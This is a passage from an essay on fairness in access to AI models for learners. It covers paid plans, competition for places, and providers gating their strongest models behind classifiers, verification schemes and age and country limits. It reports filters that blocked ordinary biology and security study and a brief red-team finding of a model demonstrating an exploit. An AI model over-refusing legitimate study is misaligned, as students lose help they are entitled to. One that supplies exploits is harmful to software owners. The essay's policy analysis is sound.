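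| **The paid model improves only the submitted work** | Payers get better marks but little else | Some students lose places to others who know no more |

When students are not competing and free users can still learn enough, only people who think inequality is bad in itself have a strong objection to paid plans. An adult who pays for a better Spanish tutor harms nobody. Rawls's difference principle and the Priority View would still support cheaper access for poor learners, because those learners would benefit, but not a ban on paid plans.

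The answer is almost as clear when students compete on work that a paid model improves without teaching them anything. Rawls, Parfit's prioritarians, and Brighouse and Swift would all have reason to object, because the poorer student loses a place and nobody learns more. Defenders of adequacy would object if losing the place left a student below the threshold. The obvious remedy is to change the assessment. A supervised exam without AI removes the advantage and leaves everyone free to study with whatever they like, so it avoids the harm of levelling down.

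The theories disagree most when the paid model does teach more and students compete for places, as with Ben and Chloe. A supervised exam would not help Ben, because Chloe really has learned more. Under adequacy, the result is acceptable if Ben still had a good enough education. Under fair equality of opportunity, it is unfair if Chloe's place depended on her parents' income. Under the Priority View, the answer depends on how much Ben lost and whether Chloe's subscription helped pay for his free plan.

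This case is probably uncommon in school-level study but may be more common in advanced courses. Paid plans probably improve take-home work more than exam results, so universities that rely on exams have less cause for concern than those that use take-home work to rank students.

Those universities also share responsibility for the unfairness. Halliday and Hankins (2020) argue that philosophers have paid too little attention to the people who supply positional goods or make them valuable, compared with those who compete for them. An AI company sells Chloe an advantage, but the university decides how many places to offer and whether to award them based on work that a stronger model can improve.

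Brighouse and Swift suggest asking why a benefit should be available only if we accept an unfair inequality. Students can often get the benefits of AI without one, because university licences can cost far less per person than individual subscriptions, as California State University's did. If a university ranks its students partly on work done with AI, giving them all the same tools is a cheap way to make the competition fairer.

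## Is it unfair to restrict the strongest models?

A university can buy every student the same subscription, but that won't include models the provider doesn't sell. In 2026, it became normal for providers to restrict access to their most capable models, mainly because of what those models could do in cybersecurity and biology.

In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the scheme as a head start for defenders. Fortune (2026) lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the partners, along with about 40 organisations that look after critical software.

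On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Some of those sessions were harmless, because Anthropic had set the classifiers to be cautious.

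Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. If Anthropic had been able to check, a Nigerian student at an American university would have lost access to both models while her American classmates kept it, and the shutdown avoided that inequality only by cutting off her classmates too.

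### Which learners lose something

Most students never meet these limits. The ones who do fall into a few groups.

| Learner | What she can't get | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Security student, 18 or over | Help from the strongest general models with writing attacks | Apply for verification, which for individuals covers defensive work only |
| Biology or chemistry student doing advanced work | The strongest models' help with research | Use a slightly weaker model, or join an approved organisation |
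| School pupil | Some chatbots, and verified access | Use a service that accepts her age |
| Student in an excluded country | The provider's whole service | Use a local or downloadable model |

Biology students had the clearest complaint. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. An update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The update was meant to let through questions from people learning the subject, among others, so the original filter had evidently been catching ordinary study. Few universities in the northern hemisphere were teaching in those weeks, which limited the damage. After the update, questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, which advanced students study, still went to a weaker model.

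In security, study is harder to distinguish from misuse, because courses teach students to attack systems so that they can defend them. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, a contest of security puzzles, many of which involve breaking into deliberately flawed programs. CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026) reports that the contest has more than a million registered users and over 14,000 classrooms. A student who asks how malware survives a restart uses the same words as someone who wants to write it. For this reason, language models have refused legitimate questions from student teams in an American cyber-defence competition.

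Anthropic has loosened these limits as well. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in software, but Anthropic sends requests for code that exploits them to an Opus model, along with requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission).

Weaker models have filters too. SC Media reports that users complained in April that Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged cybersecurity teaching material and lab exercises. That month, users filed more than 30 reports of harmless content being flagged. These reports come only from people who chose to complain, so they show that the problem exists but not how many students it affects.

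Age limits vary by company. Anthropic has required Claude's users to be 18, while OpenAI has let teenagers use ChatGPT from 13 with a parent's permission. Special schemes can have higher age limits than the chatbot. Individuals must be 18 to apply for OpenAI's verified access for security work, which excludes a 16-year-old skilled enough to win the picoCTF hacking competition.

Country limits can apply to free offers too. Dataconomy reports that a free Claude subscription for people who maintain open-source software was open only to adults living in countries where Claude is available. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered its chatbot in mainland China, but most of the Chinese students whom Strömberg and colleagues studied still used AI. A student in an excluded country without its own AI industry has fewer alternatives.

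### Getting verified

OpenAI and Anthropic now let some people apply for fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as checking who the user is more than limiting what the model can do. Anthropic started with a short list of partners and has since moved in the same direction.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated in October, has three levels:

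1. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to intrusions. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and the company aims to answer within two days.
2. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, and they must run background checks.
3. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

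Universities can apply as organisations, but the rules don't mention students or coursework. A lecturer with 200 students could not put them all through the second level, which matches what many security courses teach. An individual student could apply for the first level if she can describe her security work, though the examples given are independent researchers, open-source maintainers and people who find bugs for rewards.

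OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, requires individuals to have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Its top level is for organisations. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says approved users may use the models for security education and promises clear, objective criteria to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check and being refused anyway. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. A member of OpenAI's staff replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals" and that nobody could explain the result. This is one person's experience and may have been a software fault, but a student without an employer's support would have had even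 less chance of resolving it. Anthropic lets people apply again after seven days.

### Why gating is not just another price

Ben, who lost his place to Chloe, could fairly point out that the company could have served him too. If a provider blocks a student from using a model's hacking abilities, the student can't make quite the same complaint, because the limit is there to protect other people. Chemistry departments lock up dangerous reagents, and few students think this is unfair as long as those who need the reagents can use them under supervision.

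OpenAI warns that buying a product or signing a contract does not guarantee a place in Daybreak. But both companies' security schemes require a paid account, so poor students face an additional barrier that rich students don't. Mythos models also cost extra on Claude's Pro plan.

Whether the protection from a restriction outweighs the loss to legitimate users depends on quantities that nobody knows well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction halves a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year (0.0005 × $10 billion). If a million honest users each lose $5 worth of help a year, their loss is also $5 million and the restriction only breaks even. A filter that blocked just as many dangerous requests but 85 per cent fewer harmless ones would cut that loss to $750,000 and make the restriction clearly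 worthwhile. If attackers can get the same help from another model, the restriction prevents almost no harm, and honest users still lose out.

This arithmetic leaves out how unevenly the burden is shared. The limit makes everyone a little safer, but it mostly burdens students in two or three subjects. That is a reason to give those students another way to do the work, but not necessarily to lift the limit.

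The safety argument justifies other kinds of restriction less well. Age limits mainly protect the user herself, so one could object that a teacher or parent would be a better judge of whether she is ready. In Sierra Leone, pupils aged 13 and over used Gemini Pro in class with a teacher present. Country limits serve several purposes, including enforcing sanctions, protecting national security and stopping rival firms from copying a model. A student in an excluded country is no more dangerous than a student elsewhere, and she has no control over what her government or its companies do.

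### The advantage of being well connected

When AI providers grant access through chosen institutions, they tend to choose ones they already know. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and researchers request an application through their account representative, which a small college in Ghana probably doesn't have. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, although it said it was working with the government to add others there and abroad.

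Free schemes can have the same bias. In August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 seats on a discounted plan, with standard seats free and premium seats at $15 a month. Only the head of a research group can apply. Under Anthropic's terms, graduate students can join once a verified head adds them, so their access depends on their supervisor. The plan doesn't lift the safety limits, and biologists and chemists on it still had to use Opus models.

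The case for restricting access is that somebody has to be accountable for how the models are used. A university with a biosafety committee can check what its researchers do and discipline them, but an AI company can't do this with individual users it doesn't know. Access has also widened. Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 150 in more than fifteen countries. Individuals anywhere that Claude is sold can now apply for the first level of Anthropic's security programme.

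This defence justifies checking institutions, but not checking only existing customers. A university in a poor country may have a good safety committee but no contract with the provider. Regional bodies or national academies could vouch for such institutions, so the provider would not have to know them already.

### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The provider can't cut off users who have a copy, check their age or redirect their questions, so these models are the obvious substitute for a student who runs into a restriction. The best of them, many of which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed models.

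That lag matters little for ordinary study. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, taught about as well as far more expensive models in the GRE trial by Northcutt and colleagues. Its 31 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, so a good laptop can run it. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes. Few students could afford a server that large, though many could pay a hosting company for each use. Open substitutes are therefore cheap for school-level study but more expensive for the advanced work where students are most likely to run into a limit.

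The case for restricting a model is also weaker when attackers can easily use another one instead. The June export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, honest users all over the world lost access to a model for almost three weeks because of an ability that attackers could have found elsewhere.

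### Does any of this change what students learn?

Most students probably lose very little from these restrictions. School algebra, essay writing and introductory programming don't involve anything the filters are designed to block. A student whose question is sent to a second model still gets a strong one. Opus 4.8, the fallback when Fable 5 launched, taught as well as any other model in the GRE trial.

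The limits matter more for advanced work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a test of computer-based scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 74.6, and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7. Across a mixture of sciences, then, the safeguards lowered the score by less than a point. But a doctoral student in virology who has to use Opus for nearly everything would lose something closer to the 16-point difference between Fable and Opus, while a physicist would notice nothing.

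Those scores measure what the model can do, but students may learn as much from the weaker one. In security they might even learn more, because a puzzle contest gives them practice at finding flaws, and an AI that finds the flaws for them takes that practice away. *When AI Enters the Arena* (2026) describes ongoing research at Syracuse University into how students use AI in such a contest and whether it supports real learning. But a safety filter is a poor teaching tool, because a filter that sorts requests by topic can block hints along with answers, whereas guardrails let hints through.

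Restricting the strongest models would probably have a tiny effect on the learning gap. If 5 per cent of students took courses that the limits affect, and each learned 0.07 SD less, which is roughly what flagship models added over cheap ones in the GRE trial, the average would fall by 0.0035 SD. The fairness problem is for students who want to enter certain professions. A security graduate who has never worked with the tools that employers use may lose a job to one whose university had them.

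### When would a restriction be fair?

A restriction is fair only if the risk is real, and preferably someone other than the seller should confirm it, because companies gain publicity from describing their models as too dangerous to release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, which OpenAI at first withheld as dangerous and later released in full. The comparison is less persuasive for current models, which can break into software. On one of Anthropic's own hacking tests, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6. The difference is real, but much of the dangerous ability already exists in the model one tier below Mythos.

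The limit should also be narrow. Blocking nearly all biology questions to stop a few about weapons was defensible for a few weeks, if the alternative was to delay the model for everyone, but it would have been hard to defend for an academic year.

People need to know when a limit applies to them and have a way to challenge it. Fable 5 tells users when another model takes over for biology or security. At launch, it also had limits on developing rival AI models, which applied without notifying users. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted Anthropic's estimate that these would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. That share is small, but an affected machine-learning student could not have known whether the model was bad at her problem or had been restricted.

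The most useful change for students would be verification designed for teaching. A lecturer could register a course for one term, students could work only on practice machines that the university owns, and the university could keep the records. School pupils could take part in the same way under a teacher, which would also deal with the age limit.

Finally, a restriction should have an end date. The published rules for Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes don't include one, and so far the companies have loosened their limits at their own discretion. A review date would be enough, or a stated trigger, such as the release of a downloadable model that can do the same thing. Once such a model is out, the limit would mostly stop people who obey the rules.
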